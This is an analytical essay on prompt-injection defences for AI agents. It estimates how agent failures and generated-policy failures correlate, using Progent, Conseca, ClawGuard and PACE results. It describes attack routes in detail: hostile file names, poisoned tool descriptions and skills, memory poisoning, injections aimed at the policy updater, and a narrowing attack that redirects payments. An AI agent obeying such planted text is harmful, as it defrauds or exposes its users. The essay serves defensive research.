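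The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers complained of inaccurate claims about it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents. They had five agents, running on 23 models, write 48 programs from the original missile specification, and again found substantial common failure.

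Correlated failures reduce the benefit of redundancy but don't always remove it. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took majority votes, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures could arise without any contact between the programmers. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write that would fail on input x. This measures how hard the input is. For one particular input, two programs chosen at random fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, this becomes:

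P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that independence would give. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins whose chance of landing tails is 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, and if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is (0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 2 = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition applies.

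An agent and a policy writer do different jobs, so what is hard for one may be easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

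Suppose that 90% of requests are clear and 10% are ambiguous, and that within each group the agent's failures are independent of the policy's.

| Rate (illustrative) | Clear requests | Ambiguous requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues the attacker's call | 35% | 85% | 40% |
| Policy permits the call | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Both | 0.35% | 34.85% | 3.8% |

The overall rates are still 40% and 5%, but the attack succeeds in 3.8% of episodes, almost twice the 2% you get by multiplying those rates. More than 90% of the successes come from the ambiguous requests. No hostile text has reached the policy writer, and the two models don't have to be related.

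The older theory fits agents imperfectly because it treats inputs as random draws from normal use. An attacker usually can't choose the user's request, but chooses the planted text and the goal of the attack, and can put the text where agents with vague instructions are likely to find it. If attacks reached only ambiguous requests, the success rate in this example would be almost 35%. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the level of dependence between two versions "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured", and the case for measuring it is stronger when an attacker selects the inputs.

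### Counting proposals and admissions separately

An attack success rate counts only the attacks that both the agent and the policy fail to stop. A rate of 2% could therefore come from an agent that almost always obeys injections but has a tight policy, or from one that rarely obeys them but has a policy that permits nearly everything. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record both whether the agent proposes the attacker's call and whether the enforcer admits it.

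Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built 13 tasks and compared several defences, running 156 attack episodes per model for each defence. Four of the defences were deterministic monitors, which combine an enforcer with a set of rules. The strictest monitor limited each call to what the user's request authorised and stopped confidential data from leaving.

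Behind the strictest monitor, the 1.5B model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of the 156 episodes and the 7B model in 84%. The monitor admitted the call, and the attack succeeded, in 2 episodes (1.3%) with the smaller model and 12 (7.7%) with the larger. That is about 2% and 9% of the attacker's calls that each model proposed.

Attack success depended heavily on the monitor's rules. A plain list of allowed tools let 42% of attacks on the 1.5B model and 67% of attacks on the 7B model succeed. Checks on arguments, hardened against disguised values, reduced those rates to 9% and 22%. The models proposed the attacker's call at similar rates behind all the monitors (63–67% for the smaller model and 81–88% for the larger), so the improvement came almost entirely from B.

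All 14 attacks that passed the strictest monitor were on a single task, in which the user had authorised a report and the attacker wanted false content in it. The monitor could check that the agent was writing the right report but not that the report was true. This makes a rough test of dependence possible. The 156 episodes work out at 12 per task. If the monitor would have admitted the attacker's call every time on that task and never on the others, the published rates imply these counts:

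| Episodes behind the strictest monitor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed, monitor would admit | 2 | 12 |
| Not proposed, monitor would admit | 10 | 0 |
| Proposed, monitor would block | 98 | 119 |
| Not proposed, monitor would block | 46 | 25 |
| Successes expected under independence | 7.7 | 10.1 |

The larger model was a little more likely to obey the injection on the task where the rules couldn't stop it, so its covariance is slightly positive. The smaller model was much less likely to obey there, so its covariance is negative. Neither result is strong evidence about agents in general, because both depend on one task, and a different set of 13 tasks could reverse them. The scoring also required the attacker's exact phrase in the report, so it may have missed some attempts by the smaller model. But the same rules had a different covariance with each model, so a developer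 can't measure dependence for one agent and assume that it holds for another.

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote these rules by hand rather than having a language model write them. They acknowledge that the strictest monitor uses the same set of permissions as the program that scores which actions were authorised, which partly explains the monitor's low admission rate. The experiment shows how an enforcer performs with a nearly perfect policy, without the errors that a policy writer would add. The researchers also tested only fixed attacks, and they say their approach doesn't help when only a language model could derive the policy from the user's intent.

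They did simulate missing rules, with an attacker who controls the agent completely, so P(A) is 1, the covariance is zero and the outcome depends only on the policy. The average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, and 10 with no rules. The simulation removes rules at random, but a policy writer may be more likely to omit rules for requests that it misreads.

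The attacker's choice of goal mattered in the simulations too. Over ten attempts, an attacker who varied the injection got past the strictest monitor on 7.7% of tasks. A fully compromised agent that tried every attack in the researchers' collection succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, because the collection included other harmful actions that the rules allowed, such as putting a phishing link in a permitted email.

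Separate counts also show when a test doesn't measure the policy. With the 7B model, no attacks succeeded when the researchers combined the strictest monitor with a detector. But the model proposed none of the attacker's calls in those episodes, so the monitor had nothing to block. No attacks succeeded with the detector alone, either.

Finding the source of the dependence takes further experiments. A researcher could remove the shared input by keeping all untrusted text from the policy writer, then change the policy writer's model but not the agent's, comparing clear and ambiguous requests throughout. The results may still fit several explanations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examines whether fixed rules and language model judges fail independently, could not isolate the effect of case difficulty with its data.

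Published figures for policies that a language model writes are usually enough to estimate only one of the two rates needed to tell whether the agent and its policy fail together. For example, Progent's first policies cut attack success with GPT-4o from 39.9% to 2.5%. If the agent proposed the attacker's calls about as often with the policies as without them, the policies permitted roughly 6% of the calls that a misled agent made. To tell whether the policies permit these calls more often when the agent is misled, the researchers would also need the rate for episodes in which GPT-4o ignored the injection. They could measure it by running the attacker's call through the enforcer in every episode, whether or not the agent had proposed it.

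## Can injected text reach a policy written before the agent starts reading?

An agent has to read untrusted text to do its job, but the model that writes its policy may not have to. If the model finishes the policy before the agent opens the first email, and nothing changes the policy afterwards, an instruction hidden in that email cannot affect it. This is the best reason to treat the policy and the agent as independent, but it holds only if the attacker has no other way to reach the model that writes the policy.

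### The argument for isolation

Let the policy be π = W(o₀, T, K), where W is the policy writer, o₀ the user's request, T the list of tools and K any trusted context. The injected text, δ, is part of a later observation and isn't an input to W. It therefore can't affect π, even though W may produce different rules on different runs.

As before, A is the event that the agent issues the attacker's call, and B is the event that the policy permits it. For a single request and a single goal of the attacker, and as long as the agent doesn't see the policy, the two events are then independent:

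P(A and B) = P(A | δ) × P(B)

The attacker can keep improving the injected text δ until the agent obeys every time. P(A | δ) is then 1, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as the policy permits the call. If the policy allows payments only to the user's landlord, no wording of the injection can move money to another account.

A developer can check for isolation by looking at what the software puts in the policy writer's prompt. That is easier than showing that a model resists injections, which requires testing the model against many attacks, and it may still fail on the next one.

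Isolation removes only the part of the covariance that comes from text reaching both models. The agent and the policy writer can still both do badly on the same ambiguous requests, so their failures remain partly dependent.

According to Tsai and Bagdasarian, Conseca guarantees that no external tool action runs outside the current policy, provided that the user's input, the trusted context, the policy generator and the enforcement code are all trustworthy and the developer has connected them correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy is a good one.

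### Results for fixed first policies

The most direct evidence comes from the Progent run without policy updates, in which attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5% with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer. The policy writer saw no injected text, because it read only the user requests, which contained nothing hostile, and the tool descriptions, which the benchmark's developers wrote. The 2.5% of attacks that still succeeded therefore did so because the rules were too broad, not because injected text had contaminated them.

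In an earlier version of the paper, Shi and colleagues break the experiment down by workplace. The overall rates in that version are slightly higher, at 41.2% without a policy and 3.8% with one. The two versions aren't directly comparable, partly because the later one excludes two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

| AgentDojo suite (GPT-4o, earlier version) | Attack success, no policy | Attack success, fixed first policy | User tasks solved, no policy | User tasks solved, fixed first policy |
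|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 45.8% | 9.7% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Slack | 80.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 61.9% |
| Travel | 28.6% | 6.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Workspace | 28.8% | 0.4% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| All | 41.2% | 3.8% | 79.4% | 70.1% |

These rates amount to 24 successful attacks in 629 attempts, including 14 in banking and 9 in travel. No attack succeeded on Slack, where the undefended agent was easiest to mislead, but the defended agent also solved far fewer of the user's tasks there.

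The earlier version also compares six models as policy writers, with GPT-4o as the agent each time. Without updates, attack success was between 2.1% and 4.0% for all six. The choice of model affected utility more. The agent solved 70–71% of user tasks under policies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 61–64% under policies from GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

This fits the isolation argument. A model that is easy to mislead poses no extra risk as a policy writer if the hostile text never reaches it. Its mistakes come from misreading the request, and because Progent denies tools by default, leaving out a tool makes the agent less useful but not less secure. But the attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, with goals that its developers chose before these policies existed, and nobody in this experiment looked for a goal that the rules would allow.

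### File names and email addresses

Outside a benchmark, the model that writes the policy may read text from many people, and some of that text could be injected. Conseca's trusted context includes the names of all files and directories, which allows tighter rules but carries some of this risk.

Attackers can easily inject text through file names. An email's sender chooses the attachment's name, and anyone with access to a shared folder can name files in it. Once the user saves such a file, its name appears in the directory listing, which the policy writer reads at the start of the next task. The prototype also keeps each user's mail in a directory inside their home folder. If a mail program named the stored messages after their subject lines, any outsider could add a sentence to the trusted context by sending an email, even though the design excludes email bodies from that context.

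A hostile file name could contain an instruction, such as to allow mail to an outside address, or it could contain false information. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the cleaning company, and the directory contains an invoice whose name includes the company's name and the attacker's account number. The model writing the policy might put that number in the rule. Training the model to ignore instructions wouldn't help, because the file name doesn't contain one.

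The agent sees the same directory, so the same invoice could lead it to propose the payment. A single piece of text would then cause both A and B, which is the shared-input failure that isolation is supposed to prevent.

The Conseca trial didn't test this route. Its one planted message arrived in the body of an email, which the policy writer never reads.

### Tool descriptions from third parties

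Even if a developer gives the policy writer no trusted context, it still has to know which tools exist. In Conseca, adding a tool means adding its documentation to the prompts of both the agent and the policy writer. That is harmless if the developer wrote the documentation. Under the Model Context Protocol, however, the tool's provider supplies the description, and a hostile provider could use it to insert instructions into both prompts.

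Shi and colleagues tested a related threat on Agent Security Bench (ASB), where the attacker plants an instruction in material the agent reads and adds one malicious tool to the agent's toolset. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and no hand-written rules, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The system also updated its policies during the tasks and accepted every update automatically, so this result doesn't show how well fixed policies would work.

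The researchers found that most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of benign tools and seemed relevant to the user's task. They thought even a person would struggle to identify these attack tools without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

In these cases, the policy writer had followed the instruction in its prompt to keep only the tools relevant to the request. It could judge relevance only from the tool descriptions, one of which the attacker had written. A more capable model might detect small oddities in a description, but it still couldn't tell who had supplied the tool.

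The earlier version of the paper, which reports 7.3% attack success on ASB with Progent, also gives results for five ways of phrasing the injection. The phrasing that worked best on the undefended agent succeeded 75.0% of the time there, but only 6.75% of the time with Progent. This was the lowest rate of the five with Progent, and the others ranged from 7.25% to 7.75%. The wording apparently mattered little compared with whether the policy allowed the malicious tool, although differences this small could be chance.

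A hand-written list of trusted tools necessarily reduced attack success to zero, because the attacker's tool wasn't on it. The agent still solved about 69% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 71% without a defence, because those tasks needed only trusted tools. The list works because the developer knows where each tool came from, which the policy writer can't learn from a tool's description.

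### When the attacker writes the instructions

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from DRIFT, assumes that the attacker writes a whole component that the agent will use. This may be a tool description, a schema that defines a tool's inputs, or a skill (a reusable set of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job). The attacker also controls the untrusted text elsewhere in the agent's context and can adapt to the defence. The attack succeeds if it causes an irreversible effect that the user didn't request, or discloses a secret.

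The defender in this threat model can inspect each call and weaken or block it, but can't retrain the agent's model or see inside the tools. The researchers designed PACE, their defence, for deployments where the attacker's text reaches the context the agent plans from. They say MCP tool descriptions and skills from online marketplaces already reach that context.

They call it "trust inversion" when the attacker supplies the evidence used to decide whether to trust the attacker. For example, a reviewer may approve a skill after reading its instructions, which the agent later follows. If the attacker wrote those instructions, the review relied on the attacker's own account of the skill.

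The PACE paper illustrates the problem with a skill for sending email. The skill's code sends whatever body the model supplies, and its written instructions tell the model how to compose that body. A benign version and a malicious version have the same code and interface, but the benign instructions specify a fixed template, while the malicious ones tell the model to copy a password from its context.

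From this, Li and colleagues derive a limit on what any advance review can establish. Suppose a review gives the same result for a safe version of a component and a version that can leak secrets, and an attacker can trigger the leak. A sound review then can't exempt either version from run-time checks, because the same result must lead to the same decision, and exempting both would allow the leak. The theorem doesn't apply to reviews that can distinguish the two versions, so how often it matters depends on how well attackers can disguise a component.

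The theorem is about deciding which components to admit, but a policy writer that reads a skill's instructions has a similar problem. If the instructions describe sending a copy to an outside address as a normal part of the job, the same text may lead the policy writer to allow that address and the agent to send the copy there.

Injected text can reach one component of ClawGuard. Before a skill runs for the first time, a language model reads its contents and decides whether it is safe. ClawGuard stores an approval until the skill's content changes, so a skill whose text misleads the model once can keep running in later sessions.

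### How attacks through tools and skills compare

Zhao and colleagues describe ClawGuard's rules as uncontaminated because the model writes them before any external tool runs. They also point out that a poisoned tool description can influence the agent when the provider registers the tool, which happens before any call. Injected text can therefore reach rules written before the first call if the policy writer sees the tool descriptions.

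Their tests cover all these routes and use DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The counts below are totals across the five models, calculated from the published rates.

| Where the attack text arrives | Benchmarks | Attempts | Successes, no defence | Successes with ClawGuard | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, documents and other tool results | AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ChatInject | 4,660 | 78 | 6 | 8% |
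| Tool descriptions and other data from MCP providers | MCPTox | 2,190 | 829 | 230 | 28% |
| Tool descriptions and other data from MCP providers | MCP Security Bench | 1,400 | 328 | 76 | 23% |
| Skill files | SkillInject | 420 | 144 | 35 | 24% |

Even without ClawGuard, these models resisted instructions in ordinary tool results well (first row), and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them. Attacks through tool descriptions (MCPTox) and skills (SkillInject) worked far more often, and ClawGuard stopped a smaller share of them. With ClawGuard, 10–16% of MCPTox attacks and 6–13% of SkillInject attacks still succeeded on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where none did.

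The agent and the defence thus both did worse on the same kinds of attack, as we would expect if shared input were the cause, but there are other explanations. An attack through a skill may need only actions that the task requires anyway, so even an isolated policy writer would have to allow them. ClawGuard also combines the generated rules with fixed rules, a filter for sensitive data and the skill judge, and the totals don't show which of these failed. To test whether shared input is the cause, researchers would have to give the policy writer clean descriptions while the agent reads poisoned ones, then compare the resulting rules with those written from poisoned descriptions.

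The PACE paper includes newer results for Progent. Li and colleagues ran Progent on MCPTox and on PASB, a benchmark they cite in connection with poisoned memory and knowledge bases. For each model, they report the attack group with the highest success rate.

| Model | MCPTox, no defence | MCPTox, Progent | PASB, no defence | PASB, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% | 8.8% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
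| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 20.4% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.9% | 46.4% | 97.5% | 62.5% |

These reductions are much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo. Progent also made the agents refuse far more often on MCPTox, raising refusal rates from 0.2–28% without a defense to 46–78%. A simple allowlist led to both lower attack success (0.7–16.3%) and fewer refusals (2–56%). On ASB, too, a plain list handled untrustworthy tools better than generated policies did.

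PACE compares Progent with its own defence, so its setup may not show Progent at its best. Its figures don't show which policies hostile text had corrupted and which were loose from the start, but they do show that the AgentDojo result doesn't hold for attacks through other routes.

### Pasted text, earlier conversation and memory

The designs trust the user's request more than any other input, and Zhao and colleagues exclude attacks in which the attacker modifies the user's message. But if an honest user pastes in a supplier's email and asks the agent to deal with it, part of o₀ comes from the supplier. When the interface sends the whole message as one string, the policy writer cannot reliably separate the supplier's text from the user's.

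Conversation history can carry injected text to the policy writer once the user makes a second request. Suppose the agent has summarised the day's mail, and the user writes "reply to the second one and accept". The request alone doesn't identify the recipient or the offer. A policy writer that reads the earlier conversation can work out both, but it also reads the agent's summary and perhaps the emails. The summary is no safer than the emails, because a misled agent may have repeated the attacker's instruction in it.

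ClawGuard writes its task rules once, at the start of a session, when the history contains only the user's objective. The argument that the rules are isolated from injected text in tool results therefore applies to that first request. A follow-up request must either run under rules written for the first one or get new rules from a model whose context now includes tool results.

Injected text can also reach the policy through memory saved in an earlier session. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile email on Monday and stores a note that the user's accountant has a new address. On Tuesday, the user asks it to send the tax records to the accountant. The policy writer finishes before the agent reads anything for Tuesday's task, but it treats Monday's note as a fact about the user and allows the new address.

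Zhao and colleagues list this kind of persistence among the attacker's objectives, which the attacker achieves by changing the agent's configuration or skills to affect later sessions. ClawGuard's fixed rules block one way of doing this by stopping the agent from modifying its own configuration. Blocking a note in an ordinary memory file would require a separate rule.

Shi and colleagues tested an attack on stored knowledge using EHRAgent, which answers questions about medical records. EHRAgent looks up worked examples in a long-term knowledge base before it queries the database. The attack, AgentPoison, plants examples that lead the agent to delete a database when it should load one. Progent reduced the attack's success rate to zero with a hand-written rule that forbade deletion and arbitrary database commands in every task. After Progent blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code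 and continued with the user's question.

The poisoned examples couldn't affect that rule because no model wrote it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model that writes the policy reads the same memory as the agent. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured how often pasted text or earlier conversation changes a generated policy, so the size of these risks is unknown.

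### What isolation costs

Finalizing the policy before the agent starts reading prevents injected text in the current task's tool results from reaching it. To block the other routes, developers have to select the policy writer's inputs by who could have written them, regardless of when they arrive. The policy writer could then read what the user typed for this request, tool descriptions that the developer wrote or reviewed, and context that no outsider can set. Providers must not be able to change a tool description after the review, and developers must treat anything a model produces from untrusted text as untrusted too.

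Some other information may be usable in a restricted form. Software could replace file names with neutral labels, or supply only addresses from a directory that the company's administrators maintain. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user for more context or sanitising tool results. A strict format also helps, because a field that accepts only an account number can't contain an instruction, though the number could still be the attacker's.

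Every restriction removes something the policy writer could have used to fit the rules to the task. The writer may then allow less, which makes the agent fail at legitimate work. This happened on Slack, where the GPT-4o agent solved 13 of 21 tasks under fixed first policies, down from 20. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants colleagues' hobbies collected from Slack and posted on the company website. One colleague has answered with a link to a blog, and the policy writer can't tell from the request that the agent will need to open it.

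The policy writer can instead help the attacker by allowing too much. If a user asks the agent to pay Apple based on past transactions, the request doesn't contain Apple's account number, so the first policy may have to permit payments to any account for the task to go ahead. Shi and colleagues attribute the relatively high attack success rate in banking (9.7% under fixed first policies) to requests that gave the policy writer too little information to write a narrow policy. Isolation can therefore raise P(B) while removing the covariance caused by shared text.

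If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the policy should allow the actions those tasks require, but an isolated policy writer must not read the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian count such cases among the fundamental limitations of their design.

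## What happens when the policy must change during the task?

Some requests don't contain all the information needed to write the policy. When the user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says, the policy has to allow more actions once the agent has read the email. When the user asks it to pay Apple based on past transactions, the policy may at first allow payments to any account, but should allow only Apple's once the agent has found the account number. Both changes depend on tool results, which are also where attackers put their instructions.

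### What a fixed policy costs

Li and colleagues tested DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, comparing a strict plan with one that the system could adjust. They grouped the tasks by the number of tool calls needed. For tasks that needed one or two calls, success rates followed similar trends under both plans. For tasks that needed three or more, the agent's success rate fell sharply under the strict plan but held steady under the adjustable one.

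The researchers also picked out six AgentDojo tasks in which the user's message only points to instructions stored somewhere else. The undefended agent completed 25.7% of these, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL, whose plan can't change, completed none. Six tasks are very few, and the undefended agent also failed most of them, but CaMeL's result fits the pattern for longer tasks.

Shi and colleagues tested the 2025 version of Progent with and without policy updates, which shows the benefit of updating more clearly. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, updates raised the share of Slack tasks that the agent solved from 61.9% to 90.5%, close to the 95.2% it solved without a defence. In banking, where the first policies were often too loose, updates cut the attack success rate from 9.7% to 2.8%. Updating can therefore improve both utility and security, provided that the model updating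 the policy takes only the right information from what it reads.

### How an update reopens the path to the policy

Write Pᵢ for the policy in force at step i. After Progent's first policy, P₁, each new one has more inputs:

Pᵢ = U(o₀, T, cᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₋₁)

Here U is the language model that proposes updates, cᵢ₋₁ is the agent's last call, and oᵢ₋₁ is its result. As before, o₀ is the request and T is the tool list. If the result is an email with a planted instruction, both the agent and U read the instruction. It can then make the agent attempt a harmful call and make U propose an update that allows the call. A fixed first policy avoids this shared-input failure.

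The 2025 version split the update into two steps to limit this exposure. A language model first decided whether the call could yield anything relevant to the policy. It received the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so injected text couldn't influence its decision. If the answer was yes, a model wrote a new policy from a second prompt containing the result and the current rules. The new policy could be tighter or looser.

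This split protects the decision to update but not the content of the update. An attacker rarely needs to trigger an update, because calls such as opening an email or a bill already lead to one. The second prompt warned the model that results might contain malicious data and told it to use only the benign part. It also told it to add tools when the user had asked the agent to follow instructions found elsewhere. The updater therefore had to decide which of a document's instructions the user had authorized, which is the same decision a misled agent gets wrong.

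### When a language model could widen the rules by itself

In the 2025 version, whatever the second prompt returned took effect. Shi and colleagues compared six models as policy writers, both with and without updates, always with GPT-4o as the agent. All six date from 2024 or early 2025. Some of the overall rates below are calculated from the published results for each workplace.

| Policy writer | Attack success, fixed policy | Attack success, with updates | User tasks solved, fixed policy | User tasks solved, with updates |
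|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% | 71.1% | 76.3% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 8.1% | 60.8% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.1% | 19.4% | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5% | 13.8% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

When GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the updates, utility rose and attack success fell. With the other four models, attack success at least doubled and utility barely improved. Llama-3.3-70B's fixed policies let through the fewest attacks of all six models, but its updated policies let through the most, with attack success on Slack rising from zero to 35.2%. A model's skill at writing the first policy is evidently a poor predictor of how well it will resist hostile text later.

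The undefended GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in 41.2% of the pairs. If it attempted the attacker's calls about as often behind the policies, these figures imply that Llama's fixed policies allowed roughly 5% of those attempts and its updated policies roughly 47%. Both runs used the same agent, attacks and policy writer, and differed only in that the policy writer read tool results in the run with updated policies.

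That comes close to a direct measurement of the shared-input effect, but it doesn't show how many of the extra successes came from manipulation. Shi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have obeyed the injected text, or may have used the wrong information by mistake and loosened the rules on their own. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same updates on the same tasks without any injection and checking whether the resulting policies would have allowed the attacker's call. Shi and colleagues advise using a strong model with good safety training for updates, and concede that automating the policy in this way gives up formal security guarantees.

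Updates were also slow. They took 7.20 of the 13.25 seconds in an average task, while the agent itself took 4.50 and the first policy 1.55. Checking the calls against the rules took 0.002 seconds.

### Attacks aimed at the update

An attacker who knows that a model will revise the policy can address that model directly. Shi and colleagues tried three additions to the standard injection. One urged the model to leave the policy unchanged, another asked it in general terms to permit whatever was needed, and the third named the specific tools that the attack required. GPT-4o wrote the policy in every run.

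| Attack success by suite | Standard attack | Discourages updates | General appeal to permit | Names the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 2.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Slack | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Workspace | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| All | 2.2% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The researchers are right that the overall increase is marginal on average, but the results for individual workplaces are less reassuring. In banking, the general appeal raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 18 out of 144. Only 14 succeeded when the policy never changed, so the bank's user would have been safer against this attack without updates. An attacker who used the most effective wording in each workplace would have succeeded in 39 of the 629 pairs, or 6.2%, though choosing the wording after seeing the results somewhat inflates this figure.

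The attempt to discourage updates is harder to interpret. If it had worked in banking, attack success should have returned to about 9.7%, the rate for fixed policies, but no attacks succeeded. Either the added sentence didn't affect the updater, or it made the agent less likely to follow the original injection. All three additions were fixed text that the researchers wrote by hand and tested against only one of the two models that had handled updates well.

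### A solver between the proposal and the policy

Progent's 2026 version still has a language model propose updates, but ordinary software now decides which of them can take effect without approval. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. (This A is a set of calls, unrelated to the event A used earlier.) If P is the current policy and P′ the proposed one, the update is a narrowing when

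A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, P′ allows no tool call that P forbids. If it allows even one, the update is an expansion, so an update that removes ten permissions and adds one still needs approval.

Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Listing every possible call wouldn't work, because an argument such as an email address has practically endless possible values. Progent's policies consist of comparisons, lists and patterns over typed arguments, so it can translate them into such conditions. The 2025 version already contained a solver, but used it only to warn people when two of their rules overlapped.

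The solver compares two policies and never reads the email that prompted the change, so injected text, however persuasive, can't make it classify an expansion as a narrowing.

In the example of Alice's to-do list, the first policy allows only a search for her email. The policy then changes as the agent learns more:

| What the agent has just done | Proposed change | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
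| Found Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack | Allow reading recent mail, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion | The change waits for approval |
| Looked up the Slack account | Allow Slack messages only to the user's own handle | Narrowing | Progent applies it at once |
| Read 20 recent emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox | None, if the updater ignores the instruction; otherwise, allow sending email | No change, or expansion | The approver can refuse the expansion |

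If the approver refuses, no rule allows the agent to send email, so it can't forward the inbox. The injected email may have completely misled the updater, but the updater can't give the agent a new permission on its own.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting property "monotonic confinement". As long as nobody approves an expansion, the policies form a chain in which each set of allowed calls fits inside the one before:

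A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ A(P₃) ⊇ …

Each approved expansion starts a new chain from a larger set of allowed actions. The agent can therefore never do more than the latest approved policy allows, or the first policy if no one has approved an expansion.

### Who approves, and what the results measure

Developers can set Progent to refuse every expansion of a policy, send each one to a person, or accept them all. With GPT-4o as agent and policy writer on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 1.0% when Progent accepted every expansion, compared with 2.5% in the same version when the first policy stayed fixed. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed each expansion. About 6% of the updates were expansions that needed approval.

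The 1.0% figure doesn't measure monotonic confinement, because the system accepted every expansion. The solver still sorted the updates, but its answer didn't change which ones took effect. The result therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgement about what to add and remove, as in the 2025 version. The fall from 2.2% in the 2025 version doesn't show much improvement either, because eight of that version's 14 successful attacks were in travel, where the 2026 version leaves out two of the attacks.

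The result for manual approval does use the guarantee, but Shi and colleagues assume a security-aware user who recognises every malicious expansion, so attacks that need one fail by assumption. The zero attack success rate therefore adds evidence only about narrowing. Some attacks had succeeded under fixed policies because the rules were too broad from the start, and refusing expansions can't stop those. The updates presumably tightened the rules before these attacks could exploit them.

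The 6% figure suggests that approvals needn't interrupt people often, but AgentDojo's tasks make a low figure likely. Li and colleagues counted only six of its 97 user tasks that leave the real instructions in another document. The Progent researchers also allowed common read-only tools in advance, so the agent could look things up without expanding the policy. An assistant would need approval more often if its users regularly handed it to-do lists.

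### What monotonic confinement leaves open

By definition, monotonic confinement lets an attacker's call run only if the first policy already allowed it or somebody approved an expansion that added it, so an attack could still succeed in either case.

The guarantee A(P′) ⊆ A(P) only prevents later policies from allowing calls that the first policy, which a language model writes, did not allow. If the first policy allows payments to any account, every later policy can satisfy the guarantee and still permit a payment to the attacker. If the first policy allows every possible call, any later policy satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee provides no protection.

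An attacker can also exploit a narrowing. In the earlier example, where the user wants to pay Apple based on past transactions, the attacker could send the user a small payment with a note claiming that Apple has a new account number. If the updater reads the transaction history and relies on the note, it will limit payments to that number. Because the new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, the solver classifies the change as a narrowing, and Progent applies it without anyone's approval.

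The attacker's account was already permitted, so this update doesn't violate any guarantee, but it still leaves the user worse off. If the agent ignores the note and tries to pay Apple's real account, the enforcer now blocks the payment, and the error message could lead the agent to pay the attacker's account, the only one still permitted. Restoring the real account would count as an expansion, so the approver would have to review the legitimate payment, while the fraudulent one would need no approval. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the 2025 tests report only overall attack success, without separating attacks that narrow the policy from those that expand it.

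Shi and colleagues describe narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions. That holds for the permissions it removes, but the remaining ones may still be the wrong ones.

The other route is through the approver. Legitimate and malicious expansions both begin with a tool result that changes what the agent plans to do, and the solver can show that an update adds permissions but not that the task needs them. In the Slack example, the approver has to accept three new tools before any work can start. If Alice's email also included a request to send the inbox to "our accountant", a fourth tool would look like one more item on her list. To judge that request, the approver would need information that isn't in the policy, such as whether Alice has an accountant or really wrote that line.

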